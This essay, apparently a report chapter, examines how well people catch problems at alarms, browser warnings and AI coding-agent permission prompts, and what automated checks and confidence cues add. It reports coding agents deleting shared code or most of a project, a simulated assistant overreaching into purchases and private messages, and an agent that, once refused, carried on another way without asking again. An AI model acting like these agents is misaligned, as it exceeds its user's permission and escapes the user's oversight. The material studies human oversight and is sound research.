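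People probably respond to fewer alerts partly because of habituation and overload, and partly because they learn that an alert is seldom useful and reasonably pay it less attention. These three causes are hard to separate in records of clicks. It would help to compare alerts that people see equally often but that differ in accuracy. Habituation would reduce responses to both kinds equally, while learning would mainly reduce responses to the less accurate kind.

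### What happens when there are fewer alarms

Hiding some alarms can help people catch more problems, even if it hides a few real ones. Suppose a filter on the example monitor removes 80% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones. That leaves 198 false alarms and about 90 real ones, so 31% of the remaining alarms are real. If people respond to that same share of alarms, chosen at random, they answer about 28 real ones, up from eight without the filter. But if they were already answering every alarm, the filter would lower the number of real alarms they answer from 95 to about 90.

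In practice, the gains have been smaller. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Its pharmacists then overrode 86% of the remaining alerts, down from 93% before the change, so acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%. But removing alerts that people nearly always reject raises the acceptance rate even if nobody pays more attention to the rest.

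Training had a modest effect in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. After intensive care nurses received a manual on managing alarms, the share of alarms they dealt with effectively rose from 39% to 47%. They still silenced, ignored or delayed responding to more than half.

Another approach is to keep the alarms but make each one easier to check. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* (2018) tested a smartwatch that helped nurses decide which alarms to attend to first. Their median response time to actionable alarms was 3.3 minutes with the watch and 8.1 minutes without it. They also responded faster to non-actionable alarms (1.6 minutes instead of 3.6), which the researchers attributed to the smaller mental effort of checking each one. A glance at the watch helped here because nurses could see where to go next and then examine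 the patient.

All of these results are about responses. They don't show whether fewer patients came to harm, which is harder to measure because serious harm is rare.

Hospitals have also begun to test AI that filters alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes software that learns how each prescriber responds to alerts and suppresses some of them accordingly. Studies at single hospitals have shown that this is feasible, which is much easier than showing that it's safe. If the software learns from overrides, it also learns from mistaken ones, so a doctor who habitually dismisses an important warning would stop seeing it and have no chance to reconsider.

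New devices also add alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that looked at alerts from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30. In some cases, exhausted staff ignored the alarms or turned them off.

### Where AI output differs

A hospital monitor's alarm signals a possible problem, even if it's usually wrong, but most AI output comes with no warning that it might be false. The kitchen phone makes the same sound for the false summary as for a true one, so the sound signals only that there is something to read.

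When the example monitor is quiet, the chance of a real problem is therefore only about one in 1,800, because the monitor has just checked for one. A summary with no warning still has the base-rate chance of being wrong, 2% in the earlier example, because nothing has checked it. Someone used to devices that beep when there's trouble could easily take the lack of a warning as reassurance.

A permission prompt is more like an alarm, because it requires a decision before something happens. But an agent that asks before every command asks about the harmless ones too, so the share of prompts that matter is just the base rate of harmful commands. For the programmer, that was one in 200, close to the rate in the larger nurse study, where about one alarm in 235 was actionable.

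The nurses coped with those odds using what they knew about each patient, and lethal-rhythm alarms differed from routine ones. The programmer's prompts look alike whether the command lists files or deletes them. She also gets less feedback than a nurse, who usually finds out within a minute of reaching the bedside whether the alarm was real.

A company could add an automatic detector that warns people about doubtful AI output. But if the detector were as accurate as the monitor and 2% of summaries contained errors, about five out of six warnings would be false.

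## How many bad actions people catch at AI approval prompts

Coding agents have mostly relied on a simpler method than a detector. They ask the user for permission before acting, so the user does all the checking.

### What a permission prompt shows

A coding agent works in a loop. A language model proposes an action, such as reading a file or running a command. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. The software runs some actions automatically. For others, it first shows the user a permission prompt with the proposed action and waits for an answer, usually "yes", "no" or "yes, and don't ask again" for commands of that kind.

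*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the approval rules in six popular coding agents. Some ask before changing any file in the user's project, while others ask only about files outside it. A session can include hundreds of actions, so even an agent that asks about a small share of them can produce many prompts.

A prompt normally shows the command itself, which can be hard to read. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to replace a word in a file. Its prompt showed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched the file for the result. Only the replacement changed anything. The file's path began with "../", which meant that the file was in the folder above the one Codex was working in. If that were the wrong folder, the programmer would have to spot the mistake from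 those three characters.

Short commands can reveal even less. "python3 setup.py" takes under a second to read, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py. Someone who approves it without opening that file can't tell from the command what the code will do.

### Browser warnings and licence agreements

People were responding to security warnings long before AI agents existed. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25.4 million warnings. The browsers showed a warning when a site was on a list of dangerous sites or when they couldn't confirm its identity from its security certificate. Users could leave or click through to the site.

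| Share of warnings that people clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Five of these six warnings stopped most people. Nearly all the warnings about dangerous sites were correct, while certificate warnings also appear when a harmless site has set up its certificate badly. So people mostly obeyed the reliable warnings, much as nurses hurried to alarms for potentially fatal heart rhythms. Reliability can't fully explain this, because Firefox's certificate warnings stopped about twice the share of people that Chrome's did. Part of that gap arose because Firefox saved a person's choice to trust a site, while Chrome warned them again at every visit. One favourite site with a bad certificate could therefore add many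 click-throughs in Chrome.

Chrome also recorded how long certificate warnings stayed on the screen. Of the people who clicked through, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, whereas the same share of those who left took up to 3.5 seconds. The most common certificate error also had the quickest clicks and the highest click-through rate (82%, compared with 57% for expired certificates). Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. But someone who sees the same warning at the same harmless site every week doesn't need to think about it, so some of the quick clicks may have been good decisions.

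Extra clicks did little to stop people. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. People also rarely looked for more information, clicking Chrome's "Help me understand" link at 1.6% of certificate warnings.

A browser shows a warning because it has detected something suspicious, but a coding agent also shows permission prompts for harmless commands. In that respect, the prompts are more like software licence agreements. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog looked like a licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it, apparently without thinking. They had become habituated to the layout, and programmers could become habituated to near-identical permission prompts in the same way.

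### How often users say no

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. But when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time.

Like doctors' override rates, the 97% approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. If one command in 200 is harmful, a perfect overseer would still approve 99.5% of commands.

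The figure for plans at least shows that users are willing to say no. But plans are written in ordinary language, and people can reject one for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. So it isn't clear how much of the gap between 3% and 39% comes from closer attention.

Many users no longer see all the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. When a command runs without a prompt, the probability of looking, which is the first term in the catch-rate formula, is zero.

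### One dangerous command

To measure how many harmful commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they thought the study was about coding, not permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

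Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. With this many people, chance could plausibly have moved the figure by about two percentage points either way. An automated check that Anthropic ran on the same commands blocked 937 of them (89%). The published totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

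If Anthropic had stopped every command that either the testers or the check blocked, it would have caught 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 using the check alone. The testers blocked 15% of the dangerous commands that the check also blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they did worst where a second opinion was most useful.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or a long run of harmless commands could explain the fall. But if the testers who got through 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, part of the fall comes from comparing different groups of people.

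Suppose the programmer does as well as the average tester. At 14 prompts a day, she will see 3,500 in a working year of 250 days. If one in 200 is harmful, she will see 17 or 18 harmful commands and approve about 15 of them.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and were probably less careful. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues in which 36% of people using their own bank passwords clicked through a certificate warning, compared with 53% of all participants, some of whom were using made-up passwords. An effect of that size would raise the 13.6% considerably, but not close to 89%.

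However, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real ones may be harder to recognise because they can look like sensible steps in the task. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent started deleting the versions on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

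Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the experiment whether most people catch about one in seven or a few people catch nearly all of them. Anthropic gives neither viewing times nor a false-alarm rate for the testers. If they rejected harmless commands about as often as ordinary users reject prompts (3%), their d′ would be about 0.8, meaning they were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, and their c would be about 1.5, meaning they were strongly inclined to approve.

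The company was explaining a change to its own product. It made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps the following week. Different commands or testers might have made people look better, but the effect would have to be very large to close a 75-point gap.

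The automated check is a second AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It isn't given the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve commands it should block. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary commands. If one command in 200 were harmful, about half of its blocks would be justified at that rate, compared with 9% of the example hospital monitor's alarms.

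In the same tests, Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user wanted. The 89% figure may therefore overstate how well the check works in everyday use, though Anthropic has since changed it. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those using the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose which mode to use and may have chosen differently for risky work. An AI model graded the harm.

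### Supervising a simulated assistant

People did much better in a study published the same month. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through one day of travel preparations. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

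One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.8, roughly the same as for people using the Cumulative Consent Ledger. They spent 142.1 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, while the Ledger group took four times as long.

Some of the remaining 40% may not have been mistakes. All but four people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. The task hadn't called for this, but few people would mind it. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. Only seven people let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling.

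A second group of 44 people had help from an AI model, which let eight required actions through and asked about the other ten. With those eight harmless prompts removed, seven of the ten left were about overreach, but this group blocked slightly less of it (53.9%) than the first group did.

### Rules that led back to prompts

The 35 people in Yan's third group first set standing rules for the assistant. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information), they chose whether it should always go ahead, ask first or never do it. One might have expected them to block more overreach, because they could decide calmly in advance.

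They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at prompts. They approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about, and another 15 overreaching actions went ahead under "always" rules. Overall, the group blocked about 40% of overreaching actions. After adjustment, its block rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided every action separately (95% interval: 8 to 32 points).

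Both of the day's attempts to read private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without getting in the way of the trip. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, and some chose "ask" instead, though they couldn't know in advance what the assistant would try. People also changed their minds once a prompt appeared. Before the simulation, they had answered questions about what an assistant should never do, but they later approved 24 of 56 prompts about the same kinds of overreach.

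It isn't clear why. They spent about nine seconds on each prompt, so they don't seem to have rushed. Writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. People who chose "never" for a category got no prompts for it, so the more permissive people gave more of the answers, but this can't explain the difference in the overall blocking rate, which includes everyone. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment, but the original random sample showed a similar gap.

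Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a company that relied on such reports from its users would have missed the problem.

### Why the two catch rates are so far apart

The testers caught 13.6% of bad actions and Yan's first group caught 59.6%. The conditions differed in several ways at once:

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's first group |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | One per session | 7 of 18 |
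| What the prompt showed | A command | A description in plain words |
| Main task | Coding | Supervising an assistant |
| Number of prompts | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 |

Session length explains only a little of the gap. Even early in a session, the testers blocked just 17%.

The share of bad actions probably matters more. In the search experiment that demonstrated the prevalence effect, making targets rare raised the miss rate by 23 percentage points. If rarity had as large an effect here, it would account for half the gap.

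Plain wording must have helped too. "Read your private messages" takes about a second to read and requires no technical knowledge to understand. A person can also compare it with the task they were just given. If the prompt shows a command instead, they first have to work out what it would do, which may depend on files they can't see.

The instructions differed. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant." The testers were there to do coding work, and the prompts interrupted it. In this respect they were closer to the programmer, who wants her old files deleted and has to answer questions along the way.

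The testers' commands were clearly dangerous, while much of the overreach in Yan's study was mild and arguably useful. The gap in catch rates might have been even wider if both groups had seen equally serious actions.

Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The 13.6% figure is probably the better guide for programmers at work, whose prompts show commands that are rarely harmful. Yan's result is more relevant to someone whose phone assistant asks in plain words about buying a lounge pass, but that person may well become less careful after several weeks with few bad requests.

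### What programmers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

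If nearly half of programmers read prompts carefully, it's surprising that so few of Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command. The respondents volunteered for a survey about agents, so they may take more care than most. They may also overestimate how carefully they read. But people can also read a whole command without recognising that it is dangerous, in which case asking them to read more carefully won't help much.

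About three-quarters of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Prioritizing this way makes sense when checking takes effort, and it resembles how the nurses decided which alarms to answer first. It works less well for a harmful command that looks routine, such as the one that starts setup.py.

Some interviewees described giving up on careful review. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something," which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

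Even when a person catches a bad command and refuses it, the agent may cause the same harm another way without prompting them again. One interviewee turned down several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits they had set. Agents often try another approach after a refusal, which is useful when that approach is safe.

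### Files lost without a prompt

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Agents had wiped whole drives, overwritten work with placeholder text and leaked passwords. Some reports described weaknesses that hadn't yet caused known harm.

User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompts didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. The two groups overlap slightly.

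These counts can't give a catch rate, because someone who stops a harmful command in time has much less reason to write about it. In the reports where review failed, people had more often turned prompts off than faced one they couldn't interpret. Making the remaining prompts clearer wouldn't have helped the people who had turned them off.

People sometimes remove a protection for a good reason and forget the risk it guarded against. A user of the coding program Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

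Of the reports that made clear whether the files could be recovered, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but the command had already run.

### 1.2 seconds per denied claim

Approval can become automatic even when it is a trained professional's job. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that internal documents from the American health insurer Cigna showed its doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

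The software behind these denials was a simple matching system, not an AI agent. It flagged a test or procedure when the patient's diagnosis wasn't on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for it. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors then signed off on the denials in batches, without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 took about ten seconds. The 1.2 seconds is therefore an average over batches and doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for that long.

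One patient, himself a doctor, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that Cigna called medically unnecessary, although the test had found a deficiency. He appealed, and seven months after the test an independent reviewer decided that it had been justified, so Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal this kind of denial, so its doctors would seldom learn of their mistakes.

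Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was "incorrect" to say Cigna's doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. Cigna (2023) later said the process speeds up payments to doctors and covers a small number of relatively low-cost procedures.

ProPublica's figures don't show how many of the denials were wrong. But if doctors signed them without opening the files, they could have caught hardly any of the wrong ones, and spending ten seconds on each instead of one would have made little difference.

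## Showing how confident the AI is

A company can use a detector to attach a confidence cue to each output, rather than to interrupt people or block outputs. The cue is a word, colour, number or symbol that shows how likely the output is to be right. The man at the stove might see a question mark beside "Grandma home from hospital, dinner Sunday."

For that to work in a one-second look, he has to see and understand the question mark. It has to appear beside wrong summaries far more often than beside right ones, or he will learn to ignore it. And he has to act on it, for example by opening the chat.

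### Alarms with more than two levels

Engineers tried this idea on alarms decades ago. An ordinary alarm is either on or off, while a likelihood alarm has at least one level in between, such as an amber light for a possible problem. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms on only four people, who did a tracking task while judging from four numbers whether a signal was present. The alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks, and didn't necessarily give them more to attend to.

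Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin later ran a larger test, in which 60 people operated a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies by doing sums, and every eight seconds they had to decide whether a container needed repair. Half of them had an on-off alarm and half had a likelihood alarm with amber and red alerts. Both alarms gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. With the likelihood alarm, 16 of those alerts were red, and 14 of the red alerts were correct.

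When people had no way to check an alert, those with the on-off alarm responded to about two-thirds of alerts. Those with the likelihood alarm responded to 99% of red alerts and 31% of amber ones, and they made fewer wrong decisions. When people could check a container by clicking a button, those with the on-off alarm checked 92% of alerts, while those with the likelihood alarm checked 92% of amber alerts but only 37% of red ones. Both groups made equally few mistakes, but the likelihood group got more of its other work done.

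Adding more levels doesn't necessarily help. In a follow-up experiment where people couldn't check alerts, the Berlin researchers compared four systems, including one with four levels. Ten of the 14 people using the four-level system ignored nearly all of its weakest warnings, which were right 18% of the time, and at least half treated the stronger warnings like alarms. The best results came from an on-off alarm that went off only when the evidence was fairly strong. It was right 69% of the time, and people always responded to it. They missed fewer faults with it than with the more sensitive alarms, even though it failed to go off for more of them.

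These people had practised with feedback and knew how often each level was right, which is rare among phone users. Faults were also common, occurring in 30% of containers. But if even trained people treat a four-level scale as a yes or no, users will probably get little more from five colours on a watch than from two.

### Making doubt visible

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) gives the clearest evidence that people can use a colour cue. In the study, 120 people used an AI search tool to compare pairs of SUVs by cargo space and length. Some saw plain answers. Others saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and some of these people also saw the rest highlighted in green. The researchers designed the last comparison so that the first answer would often contain a wrong number highlighted in red.

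On that comparison, 26% of people with plain answers chose the right car, compared with 53% of those shown the red cue and 58% of those shown red and green cues. The cues helped mainly by prompting people to search again. In an earlier experiment without colours, nobody who got the wrong number searched again, although it was oddly small for the cargo space of a large SUV.

The researchers made the errors coincide with low confidence, so the experiment shows what people do with a good cue but doesn't measure how good real cues are. The red also fell on the number that people needed, and a small symbol at the end of a notification would be easier to miss.

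### What readers make of "I'm not sure"

Words need no legend, but readers don't always take them as a designer expects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
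| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People clearly understood the phrases at either end of the scale. In the middle, "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" sound almost the same, but reliance on them differed by 32 percentage points. People relied on "pretty sure" less than on a phrase that makes no claim about confidence. The percentages are all multiples of four, so each may be based on only about 25 judgements, and some of the gap could be due to chance.

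Whether the AI hedges in the first person may matter too. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI search engine that was wrong half the time. Those who saw AI answers without hedges got 64% right. When half of the AI's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but," people got 73% right. With impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but," they got 68% right, a rise that could be due to chance. People with no AI got 74% right, so the first-person hedges roughly made up for the harm done by the AI's errors. Participants took about two minutes per question, much longer than a glance.

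Hedges can be short without losing their effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people estimate how likely an AI's answer was to be right. Long explanations made people more confident than short ones did, and short explanations made them more confident than a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." But the long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The bare sentences had a median of nine words, which takes a little over two seconds to read. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

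### How well models know when they are wrong

A cue is well calibrated if the outputs it marks as 90% likely to be right are right 90% of the time. But a well-calibrated cue isn't necessarily useful. If 5% of summaries are wrong, a phone could label every one "95% likely to be right". The label would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the man at the stove decide which summaries to check.

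He needs a cue with good discrimination, meaning one that separates right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under the bell-curve model used for d′,

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

so a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76.

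In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed how well confidence scores separate models' true answers from their false ones. On realistic factual questions, the AUC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They argue that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, not by getting better at recognising what they don't know. They also conjecture that models may never be able to separate true answers from false ones perfectly.

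Some of the scores in the review came from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may do better. The review also covers facts that a model recalls without looking them up. A notification summary condenses a text the model has just been given, and the model's confidence could be more or less informative there.

Much of a model's information about its own uncertainty never reaches the reader. Steyvers and colleagues calculated each model's confidence from its internal probabilities and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the model's ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4. The gap narrowed when the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. So wording that better matched that confidence could help readers judge a model's answers, even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

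However, a low probability doesn't always mean that the model's output is likely to be wrong. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers worked with AI-written code. Highlighting the pieces of code to which the model had given the lowest probability was no better than highlighting nothing. A model may give a variable name a low probability, for instance, because several other names would be just as good, and highlighting that name doesn't help the reader. Highlighting the pieces that a second model predicted the programmers would want to edit was more useful to them.

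Asking a model to state its confidence can also fail. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, compared GPT-4's stated confidence in 27 recommendations with human ratings of how likely each was to be right. They found no reliable relationship (a correlation of 0.17). The correlation rose to 0.56 when they combined the stated confidence with how much the model's answer changed over repeated requests. Asking several times takes longer and costs more, which matters for a phone that condenses hundreds of messages a day.

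### When people act on a cue

Even a cue that people see, understand and believe may not lead to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made a prediction, then chose whether to go with an AI model's. Some saw a confidence score, given as the number of times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

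People who could see the model's confidence score were much more willing to go with its prediction when the score was above 80%, while those who couldn't see it trusted the model about equally at every confidence level. But seeing the score didn't make the final predictions more accurate. People and the model seldom disagreed when its confidence was high, and when it was low, people had good reason to doubt the model but their own predictions were no better.

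A warning that the AI may be wrong therefore needs to be paired with some better way of finding the answer. This explains some of the differences between experiments, though not all of them:

| Experiment | Cue | Could people look for the answer elsewhere? | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Score out of ten | No | None found |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Wording matched to the model's confidence | No | None found |
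| SUV comparison | Coloured numbers | Yes | 26% to 53–58% on the misleading task |
| Kim and colleagues | "I'm not sure, but" | Yes | 64% to 73% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Bar, diagram or red words | Yes | None found |

The exception in the last row comes from *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words in red, and a fourth saw no cue. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

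The cues changed people's behaviour in ways a designer might not want. Red words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw the diagram opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no cue, and searched the web less, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The researchers deliberately used ordinary methods of estimating uncertainty, which are often overconfident, so a better cue might have helped. Each group also saw a different kind of graphic, so it isn't clear whether the level of detail or the design caused the differences.

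A cue can help the man at the stove because he can open the aunt's message with one tap. It helps the programmer less if her prompt marks a command as doubtful and she can't work out what the command does. She can still deny the command, but then she is relying entirely on the cue.

### Explanations on a watch

A designer could also show why an AI suggests something and let the user judge. Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated smartwatch. Forty-four people watched 30-second videos filmed from someone's point of view, imagined that they were that person, and then accepted or dismissed an AI's suggestion for what to do next on a device. Each person saw ten suggestions in each of four formats:

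- no explanation
- an explanation in ordinary sentences, which people could scroll through
- a structured explanation, with an icon and a few words each for the person's goal, activity, object and location
- the same structured explanation, shown automatically only when the AI's confidence was low and otherwise hidden behind a button

Half of the suggestions in each set were ones in which the AI had low confidence.

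| | Extra decision time, compared with no explanation | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 4.6 s | No clear change |
| Structured, always shown | 1.9 s | Up about 7 points |
| Structured, shown when confidence was low | 2.7 s | No clear change |

People found the structured explanations less effort to read, but 23 said the icons or the links between icons were hard to understand. Always showing an explanation, in either format, increased trust, but showing one only when the AI's confidence was low didn't. Thirty people complained about the extra effort of using that low-confidence version.

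Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether people's decisions were right, so the experiment can't show whether any format helped people catch errors. The extra suggestions people accepted could have been good ones they would otherwise have dismissed, or bad ones that the four icons made look convincing. The researchers suggest that the icons may have left people less time to "overthink," and that the added trust may be superficial. Participants sat at a desktop computer with nothing else to do, so the measured times are probably longer than people would spend on a real watch.

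In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw an AI's answer and then an explanation for it. Their confidence rose over the course of the experiment, but their accuracy was 49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after it. If explanations mainly persuade, showing them only when the AI is unsure would persuade people in the cases where it is most likely to be wrong. The watch experiment found no sign of this in the overall acceptance rate, but the designer would do better to show a plain "not sure" instead of an explanation.

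### The errors without a flag

A cue that marks doubtful outputs also changes how the unmarked ones look. Suppose a phone shows 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a cue flags 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. On average, this gives:

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 47.5 | 39% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 902.5 | 2.2% |

The cue flags 77.5 outputs, but most of them are correct, just as most of the hospital monitor's alarms are false. It also fails to flag 20 wrong outputs, which now look approved because they have no flag.

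A missing flag is a genuine reason to trust an output more, because it lowers the chance of an error from one in 20 to about one in 46. But that alone can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Take the person from the earlier invented example, who has a d′ of 1.15 and a c of 1.38 and catches 21% of the errors they look at. The odds that an output is right have risen from 19 to 1 to about 45 to 1. By the formula for the best threshold, the person's c should therefore rise by

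ln(45.1/19) / 1.15 ≈ 0.75

At the new c of 2.13, they would catch only 6% of the unflagged errors they look at. The change in c is a sensible response to rarer errors, whereas someone who took a missing flag as a guarantee that the output was correct would catch no unflagged errors.

Whether real people respond this way is less clear. The best available evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, whose AI hedged only half of its answers, so that the other half had no warning:

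| What people saw | Got it right when the AI was wrong | Got it right when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| "I'm not sure" on other answers, but not this one | 43.6% | 92.2% |
| "I'm not sure" on this answer | 52.0% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal hedge on other answers, but not this one | 32.8% | 94.8% |
| Impersonal hedge on this answer | 48.0% | 83.1% |

People who saw hedges on some answers caught errors in the unhedged ones at least as often as people who never saw a hedge. Seeing "I'm not sure" now and then may have made them more careful with the other answers. But the researchers had assigned the hedges at random, so a missing hedge carried no information, and people had little chance over eight questions to start trusting answers because they lacked one. One participant did report assuming that the AI was mostly correct when it "seemed confident."

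In the SUV experiment, too, people who saw colour cues didn't check confident answers any less than people without them. Among those who had asked for the whole comparison at once, 5 of 24 people with cues asked a useful follow-up question about a correct answer, compared with 2 of 19 without. These numbers are very small, and most people hadn't yet had a warning from the cue.

Other findings point the opposite way. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, high confidence scores made people more willing to follow the model, and some high-confidence predictions are bound to be wrong. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people who saw red highlighting agreed with 57% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 52% for people without cues. That difference could be chance. The highlighting may also have made the rest of the answer look checked, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.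 None of these studies lasted long enough for the kind of complacency seen in the driving studies to develop. A better test would give people a reliable cue for several weeks, then measure whether they catch fewer of the errors it misses than people who never had it.

The cue could still help even if people stopped checking unflagged outputs altogether. Someone who opened the source for every flagged output, and found the error each time, would catch 30 of the 50 errors. People would catch about seven at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, and about 30 at the 59.6% rate of Yan's first group. So relying on such a cue would hurt only people who were already checking carefully.

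The example cue, with an AUC of about 0.91, is also better than most real ones. At an AUC of 0.79, a typical value in Yona and colleagues' review, a cue that flagged 5% of correct outputs would flag only about 15 of the 50 wrong ones. Anthropic's testers would still benefit if they followed every flag, but Yan's group would catch about half as many errors as before.

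## Adding friction and asking less often

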